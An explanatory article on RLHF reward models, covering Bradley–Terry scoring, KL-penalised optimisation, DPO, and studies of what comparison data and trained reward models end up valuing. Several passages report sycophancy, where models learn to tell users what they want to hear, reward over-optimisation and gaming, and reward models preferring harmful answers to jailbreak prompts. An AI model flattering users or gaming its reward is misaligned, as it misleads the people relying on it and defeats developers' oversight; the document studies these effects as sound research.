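# Reward models in RLHF: which human values they encode and how the weighting shifts during training

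## How a reward model turns human comparisons into a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those picks and gives any answer a numerical score. The language model then trains to produce answers that score highly. Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it to teach models to summarise text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 across a wide range of written requests to produce InstructGPT. Most later work follows this version.

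People care whether an answer is true, kind and careful about risks, and how long it takes to read. The reward model combines all of this into one score, so it must set how much of one value makes up for less of another. It learns these trade-offs from the comparisons, and for the most part nobody chose them.

### From example answers to a trained policy

InstructGPT began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers to about 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from the contractors and some from OpenAI's customers.

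Good demonstrations are expensive. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have a single correct answer to imitate, but people can often compare two answers easily. So for each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors also ranked four to nine of the model's answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

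To build the reward model, the team removed an SFT model's final layer, which produces next-word predictions, and trained the network to output a single number instead. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model throughout, even for a 175-billion-parameter language model, partly to save computing power and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable.

The last step needs no new human labels. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy answers prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely, in steps small enough to keep training stable. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model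 over a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues stated that these preferences were mostly those of their labelers and researchers, rather than "human values" in any broader sense.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Nobody gives the reward model scores to copy. Its training data hold only picks, so the method needs a rule that links scores to picks. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

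P(A beats B on prompt x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When two answers have equal scores, each wins 50% of the time. If A scores 1 point higher, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. The score gap is therefore the log-odds of the preference, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing.

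Training adjusts the network to make the observed picks as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

and the training procedure lowers its average over all pairs. A pair that the reward model gets right by 2 points costs 0.13, a tie costs 0.69, and a pair that it gets wrong by 2 points costs 2.13.

Raters often disagree on similar pairs, and how they split determines the size of the score gap. If raters prefer one sort of answer to another 80% of the time, a huge gap would give a low loss on those comparisons but a high loss on the other 20%. The average loss is lowest when the gap equals the log-odds of the split, log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The gap therefore measures how predictably people choose, which can differ from how much they care. For example, if nearly everyone mildly prefers shorter answers but people disagree strongly about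 blunt ones, brevity gets the larger gap.

Labelers often disagree about which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They also trained reward models on the choices of four groups of labelers and tested them on a fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

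The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted picks. Comparisons can determine how far apart two answers to the same prompt are, but they don't set a zero point or provide a basis for comparing answers to different prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the amount added can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the predicted preferences or the best policy. Developers who want a zero point have to choose one. Ouyang and colleagues set theirs so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

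In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one public reward model to score three public sets of comparisons. The rejected answers in one set averaged 12.08, while the preferred answers in another averaged −4.23. This doesn't mean the first set's rejected answers are better than the second set's preferred ones. Only the gap between preferred and rejected answers within each set is meaningful, and it was about 5 points in the first and about 4 in the second.

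### What a value weight is

Because score gaps are log-odds, we can state exactly how much weight a reward model gives an attribute, which is any property of an answer that someone can name and measure, such as accuracy, length or agreement with the user. An attribute's value weight is how much the reward changes when that attribute changes and the others stay fixed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that raters pick an accurate answer over an inaccurate one 80% of the time when both are equally warm, and a warm answer over a cold one 60% of the time when both are equally accurate. The weights are then log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 for accuracy and log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 for warmth. An accurate, cold answer therefore scores 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98 higher than an inaccurate, warm one, and raters should pick it about 73% of the time.

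| Comparison | Score gap | Predicted share for the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate against wrong, equally warm | 1.39 | 80% |
| Warm against cold, equally accurate | 0.41 | 60% |
| Accurate and cold against warm and wrong | 0.98 | 73% |
| Accurate and warm against cold and wrong | 1.79 | 86% |

Warmth only partly offsets inaccuracy here. A wrong answer beats an accurate one 20% of the time when the two are equally warm, and 27% of the time when the wrong answer is warmer.

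Adding the weights assumes that warmth is worth 0.41 whether the answer is right or wrong, and whether the message is about tax or a bereavement. Real raters may well behave differently. If they cared about warmth only when an answer was right, the warm, wrong answer would still win only 20% of the time. The sum also treats all raters as one population, which Liu and colleagues identify as a weakness of the standard model. A 60% rate for warmth gives a weight of 0.41 whether everyone leans slightly towards warm answers or six in ten raters always want them and the other four never do.

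Liu and colleagues describe the general case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and fitting the Bradley–Terry model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. In an actual reward model, the features are the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer (4,096 numbers in Meta's LLaMA 7B), and none of them has a label such as "warmth". Researchers therefore have to measure how heavily the model weights a value by changing one attribute of an answer and recording how the score changes.

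Developers indirectly influence how a reward model weights different values. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for something potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, but asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned a different standard from the one used to judge the finished model.

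### Optimising the policy against the score

A policy that did nothing but maximise the score would move towards whatever strange answers the reward model happens to overrate. Standard RLHF therefore puts a price on moving away from a reference policy, usually the SFT model. The price depends on the KL divergence, a measure, in nats, of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference policy's. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. The quantity to maximise is

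average reward − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy and η the optimisation strength. The larger η is, the cheaper it is for the policy to move. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(η × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The new probability of each answer y is its probability under the reference policy times a factor that grows exponentially with its score, divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy therefore stays at zero, whatever its score.

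Suppose the reference policy gives only the accurate, cold answer and the warm, wrong one, each half the time. With η = 1, the new policy gives the accurate answer 73% of the time, which is also how often raters would pick it. With η = 3, it does so 95% of the time, so strong optimisation turns a majority preference into nearly uniform behaviour. In practice, training only gets near this solution. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that algorithms such as PPO approximate it if they run close to convergence on a flexible enough network.

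Papers on RLHF use the same symbols for different quantities. Ouyang and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues use β for the penalty coefficient, so a large β keeps the policy close to where it started. Shapira and colleagues use β for optimisation strength, so a large β lets the policy move further away. The survey by Liu and colleagues uses τ for the penalty coefficient, η for the reward model's parameters, and sometimes β for a rater's reliability. From here on, η means optimisation strength, the inverse of the penalty coefficient, whatever letter the original paper used.

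A reward model is also useful without further training of the policy. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so n plays the role that η plays in training. With n = 4 in the example, the accurate answer is chosen 94% of the time, because the warm, wrong answer is chosen only if all four draws are warm and wrong (a 1 in 16 chance). The result would be the same if the accurate answer's lead were 0.01 instead of 0.98, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. Training with a KL penalty, by contrast, depends on the size of the gap. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-n reweights each answer by a power of its rank among the answers that the reference policy would give.

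Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution above and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = (1/η) × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + (1/η) × log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another. The resulting loss contains only the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities, so developers can train the policy directly on the human comparisons. The reward is now implicit in the policy, and an answer's score is how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference policy did, on a logarithmic scale. That score still contains value weights, even though there is no separate network to inspect for them. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning instead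 because they wanted the reward to act on the policy's own fresh answers.

### Where learned reward models are still in use

Developers now use other kinds of reward for much of the training that relied on human comparisons in 2022. In mathematics and coding, a program can check an answer against a known solution or run tests on it. For open-ended tasks, developers can write a rubric, have a language model grade each criterion, and combine the grades into one score. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on program checks or rubric scores as a standard stage after pretraining, and *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes rubrics as increasingly the default for open-ended work. Rubrics have the advantage of putting the criteria in writing, but the result depends heavily on the grading model, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026)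 notes. AI feedback is closer to RLHF. A language model makes the comparisons instead of human raters, and a reward model can train on them in the ordinary way.

Learned reward models still score the qualities that no program can check, such as tone, style and general helpfulness. Chang and colleagues use theirs in the last of eight training stages, after mathematics, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use. They put it last because they consider a learned reward the easiest to game and want to expose the policy to it as briefly as possible. That stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. They could not use the reward model for everything because it was unreliable at judging whether an answer met a complicated set of instructions. NVIDIA follows a similar order in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), with program-checked rewards first, then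 software engineering, then RLHF.

Newer reward models are often generative, meaning they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) goes through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that older reward models, which output a single number, do better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gain little from growing to 70 billion, while generative ones improve substantially between 7 and 32 billion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system with no single-number reward model. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself grades answers using rubrics, and training improves both its grading and its answers.

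### What "shifting weights" can mean

The statement that a model's value weights shift during training can refer to three separate processes, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The weight a reward model gives each value changes as it trains on comparisons. The weight on accuracy or length may grow quickly at first, level off, or change sign as the model trains on more pairs. A researcher could observe these changes by saving copies of the reward model at intervals and having each copy score the same answers.

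When that training ends, the standard pipeline freezes the reward model and trains the policy against it. This changes the policy and its expressed values, meaning the values its answers show. In the worked example, the reward gap between the accurate, cold answer and the warm, wrong one stayed at 0.98 while the share of accurate answers rose from 50% to 95%. The share rose because the policy was optimized more strongly against the same reward, though someone who looked only at the answers might conclude that training had come to reward accuracy more.

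Developers can also change the reward signal between rounds. Ouyang and colleagues describe a loop in which labelers compare answers from the current best policy, a new reward model trains on those comparisons, and a new policy trains against that reward model. Chang and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for excessive length from the reward model's score, which changes the overall weight on length without changing the reward model. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the generative reward model judges answers by written principles, if it has any, and NVIDIA's developers can change those principles between rounds of RLHF without retraining the model.

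DeepSeek-V4 departs from this scheme by using one network as both judge and policy and training both roles at once. The judge's standard can therefore change while the policy is optimising against it, so a change in the answers alone no longer shows whether the policy or the standard has changed.

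## What comparison data teach a reward model to value

An attribute gets a value weight from comparison data only if it differs between the two answers in at least some pairs and the difference predicts which answer people pick. Liu and colleagues note that anything the two answers share cancels out of the fit. If every pair consists of two polite answers, the data contain no information about politeness, however much the raters care about it.

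*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences, the attributes that vary within pairs of answers, from its expressed preferences, the attributes that predict which answer people choose. How developers generate the answers largely determines which preferences a dataset can measure. Participants in two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, were asked to hold conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, and the answers in each pair differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's developers prompted a single model for four answers with diverse values, and those answers differ more in substance, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

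### When attributes rise together

Two answers usually differ in several ways, and the raters' choice doesn't show which difference mattered. Suppose raters care only about accuracy and pick the accurate answer 80% of the time (an invented figure), and the accurate answer is also the longer one in every pair because correct answers tend to explain more. The data then fix only the sum of the weights on accuracy and length, at 1.39 (the log-odds of 80%). Many splits of that sum fit the data equally well, and their predictions differ only for pairs that the dataset doesn't contain.

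| Accuracy weight | Length weight | Accurate and long beats wrong and short | Accurate and short beats wrong and long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 80% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 20% |

Factors other than the raters' choices must determine which of these rows the reward model learns. A standard penalty on large weights would favour the even split. A network that detects length more easily than accuracy could end up near the bottom row.

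Adding enough pairs that separate accuracy from length solves the problem. For example, ten added pairs could each set a short, accurate answer against a long, wrong one. If raters pick the accurate answer in eight of them, the length weight falls to zero. If they pick it in only six, the weights are 0.90 for accuracy and 0.49 for length. Raters who prefer the accurate answer 80% of the time would pick it in six or fewer of the ten pairs about one time in eight.

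A reward model can also learn to value length when length is imperfectly correlated with accuracy. Suppose the model can't detect accuracy, raters choose the accurate answer 80% of the time, and the longer answer is the accurate one in 90% of pairs. The longer answer then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, so the model gives length a weight of 1.05 even though no rater cares about it.

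Movva and colleagues found that, in Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so this looks like a case of misplaced credit. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalise the topic itself, even in answers to questions where it matters.

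A few hundred comparison pairs can be enough to make a reward model weight a feature heavily. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with about 71,600 comparisons and removed every example containing the format they wanted to study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 further pairs that differed only in format. An unbiased model should favour each version about half the time.

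| Share of biased pairs added | Answer with bold text wins | Answer with a list wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The added 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. The way the loss is calculated helps explain why so few are enough. The answers in each added pair differ only in format, so no other attribute can account for the preference. The label always favors the same format, so a larger score gap in its favor always lowers the loss. The researchers had also removed the format from the rest of the data, so no other pair favored an answer without it over one with it. Ordinary datasets do contain such pairs, so the same number of biased examples would probably have less effect there. But ordinary datasets also favor formatting to begin with. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users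 compare two models' answers, 38.8% of preferred answers contained a list, against 31.7% of the others.

### Which values the datasets contain

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up a taxonomy of seven groups of values from the philosophical literature. Five annotators used it to label 6,501 entries in hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Information seeking was the most common group, at 37% of entries, followed by wisdom and knowledge at 31%. Empathy and helpfulness accounted for 6%, and justice and rights for 3%. The team then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of hh-rlhf and two other datasets. In a check of 500 of the classifier's labels, 84% were correct.

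These shares measure how often each value comes up, not how much raters reward it. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the preferred entries in hh-rlhf and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights made up 1.76% of both. One would expect the shares to be nearly equal, because both entries in a pair contain the same conversation up to the last reply, and many of the labels describe what the user wanted. A request for directions counts as information seeking whichever reply the rater prefers. A rare value could still carry a large weight, but a reward model would have few examples to learn it from. This scarcity is the main worry that Obi and colleagues draw from their counts.

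Movva and colleagues' method estimates weights without requiring anyone to choose the attributes in advance. For each pair, they take the difference between the two answers' text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. A small network called a sparse autoencoder breaks each difference into recurring features, on average four out of a possible 32. A language model describes each feature in words, and a logistic regression estimates how well each feature predicts the choice with length held fixed. Across seven datasets, these features captured about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance.

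Raters in most of the datasets preferred direct answers and structured formatting. Many other preferences varied by dataset, and some reversed. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request, often one for toxic content, lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. In hh-rlhf, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in hh-rlhf. Developers often pool such datasets, so the weight the combined data give to refusal or humour depends on how many pairs each source contributes.

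The team also showed that a developer can change one weight without much effect on the others. They took up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the preferred and rejected labels. A reward model trained on the original labels chose the safe answer on 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing. A model trained with 1,000 labels swapped chose it on 46.2%, and scores on other subjects stayed about the same. The audit leaves a gap on accuracy, since the researchers excluded questions with objectively correct answers. They did so partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right.

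A well-estimated weight may also not reflect a value that anyone holds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from non-attitudes, where the rater has no real view, preferences constructed on the spot, and artefacts of how the question was asked. It proposes checking whether people give the same answer later or under a different wording. Asking people what they value is a poor substitute. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared PRISM participants' stated priorities with the weights their choices implied for measurable text features, and found an average relationship near zero. Length was an exception, since people who asked for shorter or longer answers tended to choose them.

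### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the best-studied case of a weight that developers didn't intend. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 attributes, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness, then used these comparisons to fit a logistic regression to the human choices. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in unseen pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

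Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive attributes, though not always the first. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning. With the others held fixed, no attribute changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.24. That effect is modest, but Shapira and colleagues show formally that optimisation can magnify a small preference. GPT-4 had judged separately whether an answer matched the user's stated beliefs and their implied beliefs, but the regression couldn't reliably separate the two effects, so the researchers reported them together.

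In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers a user's misconception with two replies, one that explained the mistake and one that agreed persuasively. Five workers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the truthful reply, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The judges were not the users who held the misconception, so flattery can't explain their errors. They sometimes couldn't tell which reply was right, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn the same mistakes.

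But agreement is often the right response, and the 2023 regression didn't separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did so with a language-model grader that first judged whether the user's claim was valid and then how far each answer endorsed it. The more agreeable answer was preferred more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the most common result was that the two answers were equally agreeable.

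| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

These results weaken the idea that people simply like to be agreed with. Arena voters rewarded agreement with bad moral and interpersonal claims, but Community Alignment's annotators slightly penalised it. The instructions may explain some of the difference, since Arena users vote for whichever answer they like, while Community Alignment was designed to study values. The margins are also raw differences, with no control for length or anything else. In a dataset full of valid claims, raters may reward agreement because the user is right, and the reward model may still learn that agreement is good in general. Agreement and correctness, like length and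 accuracy, can be told apart only in pairs where they conflict, which here means pairs where the user is wrong.

### From the data into the reward model

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) tested what a reward model learns from comparisons by scoring the same data before and after training. It used two versions of a public 435-million-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project. One was trained on three datasets about tasks such as summarising and answering questions, and the other was also trained on hh-rlhf. GPT-4 labelled the 160,800 pairs in hh-rlhf for 19 features: helpfulness and harmlessness, which the training was meant to instil, and 17 "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which it might instil by accident.

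Their first measure, feature imprint, approximates the weight a reward model gives to each value. It is estimated by regressing the reward score on all the features, with an adjustment for each prompt. After training on hh-rlhf, the imprint for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the imprint for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The negative figure means that the earlier model scored harmless answers lower than harmful ones, other things equal. These changes are direct evidence that a reward model's value weights shift during its own training, although two snapshots can't show how the weights changed between them.

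Alignment resistance is the share of pairs in which the trained reward model still scores the rejected answer higher. It was 26%, down from 43% before training. Training corrected 26% of all pairs but also reversed 8% that the earlier model had ranked as the humans did. Much of the resistance is due to the labels. GPT-4 rated the two answers as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs. In the rest, its rating matched the human choice for 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but for only 34% of those that the reward model got wrong both times. The much larger reward model that Sharma and colleagues cite also matched only about 72% of the human choices in this data.

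The third measure, alignment robustness, tests whether changes in style alter the reward model's ranking. The researchers had another language model reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tested, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When rewording made a preferred answer less positive, the odds that the reward model would misrank a pair it had previously ranked correctly rose by 13%. The effect is small, but the researchers measured it by changing the text, whereas the imprints rest on correlations and on GPT-4's labels, some of which changed when other models did the labelling.

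### One score for people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when raters don't all share one set of weights. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but that the reward model never sees, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater followed. The paper proves that, with hidden context, the fitted scores rank answers by their average chance of beating the other answers. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. The proof assumes that the data cover all pairs of answers evenly and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

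The Borda count can pick one answer even when most people prefer another. For example, five raters might rank three replies to a medical question: a direct answer, a hedged answer and a refusal. Three raters rank them direct, hedged, refusal, and the other two rank them hedged, refusal, direct. The Borda count picks the hedged answer, although three of the five raters prefer the direct one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes with colours.

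| Reply | Borda points | Average win rate | Fitted reward (refusal set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 7 | 70% | 1.55 |
| Direct | 6 | 60% | 1.24 |
| Refusal | 2 | 20% | 0 |

Three of the five raters prefer the direct answer to the hedged one, yet the hedged answer gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that the hedged answer beats the direct one 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. The hedged answer scores higher because it always beats the refusal. Without refusals in the data, the direct answer would score 0.41 higher than the hedged one. So the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developers sampled. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists a related weakness, in which adding near-copies of an option can change the winner. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), reweighting the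 Bradley–Terry loss can protect against this.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three who want a direct answer falsely ranked the hedged answer last, the direct answer would win with 6 points, against 5 for the refusal and 4 for the hedged answer.

Comparison data can also favor a majority's slight preference over a minority's much stronger one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Suppose that information about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students, is a slight nuisance to 80% of users, worth −1, but is worth +10 to the other 20%. Including it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2 on average. But 80% of comparisons go against it, so the reward model scores a response that includes it 1.39 lower than one that leaves it out. More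 data wouldn't help, since the researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also caution that weighting people by the strength of their preferences gives influence to whoever holds the most extreme ones.

Hidden context can also come from the criterion raters use, not just from differences between people. In hh-rlhf, raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the standard data given to the reward model don't include which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness pairs, one on the harmlessness pairs, and one on both. They then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer.

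| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful answer for a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, a compromise that neither set of raters had been asked to make. The researchers' alternative gives each answer a distribution of scores, which widens when the data disagree. Judging answers by the low end of that distribution cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4%, and the model scored 66.2% on helpfulness.

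Actual reward models can't score every answer independently, because similar answers have similar internal features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Under the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of similar losses, the fitted reward can rank B above A even when every voter prefers A. The proof uses two candidates with almost identical features. Comparisons among the other candidates determine the weight on the tiny difference between these two, and can give that weight the wrong sign. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't establish how often it occurs in practice.

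*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also cites a proof that anonymous pairwise choices can't identify the mix of rater types in a population, and that this requires rankings of at least three answers. InstructGPT's contractors produced such rankings, but the standard loss breaks them into pairs. Recording who made each choice also helps. Using annotator identities from the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, a minority hidden by the dataset's strong average preference for lists.

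One reply is that a model serving many people has to combine their preferences somehow. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every preference-learning objective is in effect a collective decision rule, even if its designers don't think of it as one. The Borda count also has an advantage, since it selects answers that many people find acceptable. Other rules have different trade-offs. *Jackpot!* proposes maximal lotteries, which choose at random among answers when none beats all the others by majority. In the medical example, the direct answer beats both others, so the policy would always give it, and the two raters who like it least would get nothing they want. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for a policy that reflects each group's share of the population.

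Developers can avoid some aggregation by recording the context of each comparison. If they know which pairs concern harmlessness, they can train a separate reward model on those pairs, though they must then decide how to combine the two models' scores. They can also fit weights to individual users. Movva and colleagues did this for the choice between paragraphs and lists, and prediction improved by about one percentage point. They recommend limiting such personalisation to low-risk attributes like format, because a reward model that adapted to each user's politics could trap people in echo chambers.

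## What tests of finished reward models show they favour

A trained reward model can score any text, including answers no rater saw, so researchers can find out what it favours by choosing texts and comparing their scores. The findings concern both values (what an answer claims or endorses) and style (its wording, length and layout). The evidence on style is firmer, largely because it is easier to lengthen an answer without changing what it says than to change only the opinion it expresses.

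### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten public reward models score every one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the units in which a language model reads and writes text. Each model's vocabulary has about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including words, parts of words, emoji and fragments of code. Because the search covers the whole vocabulary, it can find preferences that nobody thought to look for.

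All ten models ranked high on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, but they disagreed a good deal. One model ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first and "opportunity" high. The first model scored slurs and words for violence lowest, while the second's lowest scores went mostly to fragments of code. The two were built on different base language models, and differences in base model explain a small part of the disagreement among the ten.

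The researchers also compared the models with people, using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices on about 7,500 topics. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. On average, any two reward models ordered roughly 78% of topic pairs the same way, and a reward model agreed with the website's visitors on roughly 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

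High scores carry more information than low ones. In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. In eight, scores rose more steeply with emotional tone among positive words than among negative ones. Agreement with people was also weaker for the 100 topics that people ranked lowest than for the 100 they ranked highest. This asymmetry may suit a method that pushes the policy towards high scores, but a reward model that barely distinguishes bad from terrible is less useful for steering a policy away from harm. Christian and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the cause may be that raters are asked which answer is better, never which is worse.

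As answers to a question about the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, as they should. But the earlier ranking did not simply reverse. Evasive answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both questions, and many tokens scored badly on both. Half of the models separated negative words more sharply than positive ones on the worst-thing question. A reward model's scores for words therefore depend on the wording of the question, and no single list of scores shows which values it encodes.

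Common English words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This could be because positive words are generally more common, so the researchers repeated the analysis controlling for each word's emotional tone.

| Question asks for | Models that favour common words | Models that do so with tone held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The greatest thing | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
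| The worst thing | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Tone explains much of the effect in the two positive questions but not in the negative one. Some of the effect probably comes from the base model's training in predicting text, since the comparison data should teach a reward model which answers people prefer rather than how common the words are.

The most troubling result about values is that reward models give low scores to some words for groups of people. EloEverything's visitors ranked "Black people" at about 200, while the reward models' average rank was 6,591. "Homosexuals" was among the lowest-scoring tokens in one model, below most of the code fragments. The researchers think such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers of safety data, so the reward model learns to penalise the word itself. Movva and colleagues' finding on sustainability looked like the same kind of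 error. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and a differently worded question, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

### Survey questions and stereotypes

To compare reward models with particular groups of people, Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven public reward models score every answer option for 493 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. Elle then converted the scores for each question into shares that add up to 100%, using an exponential formula that is the Bradley–Terry formula when there are two options. Finally, Elle measured how closely these shares matched the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale from 0 to 1.

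The strength of the match depended mainly on the reward model. On a second set of questions, from PRISM, the match with all participants combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the models tended to rank the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They matched people from the American South with less formal education best, and matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views worse.

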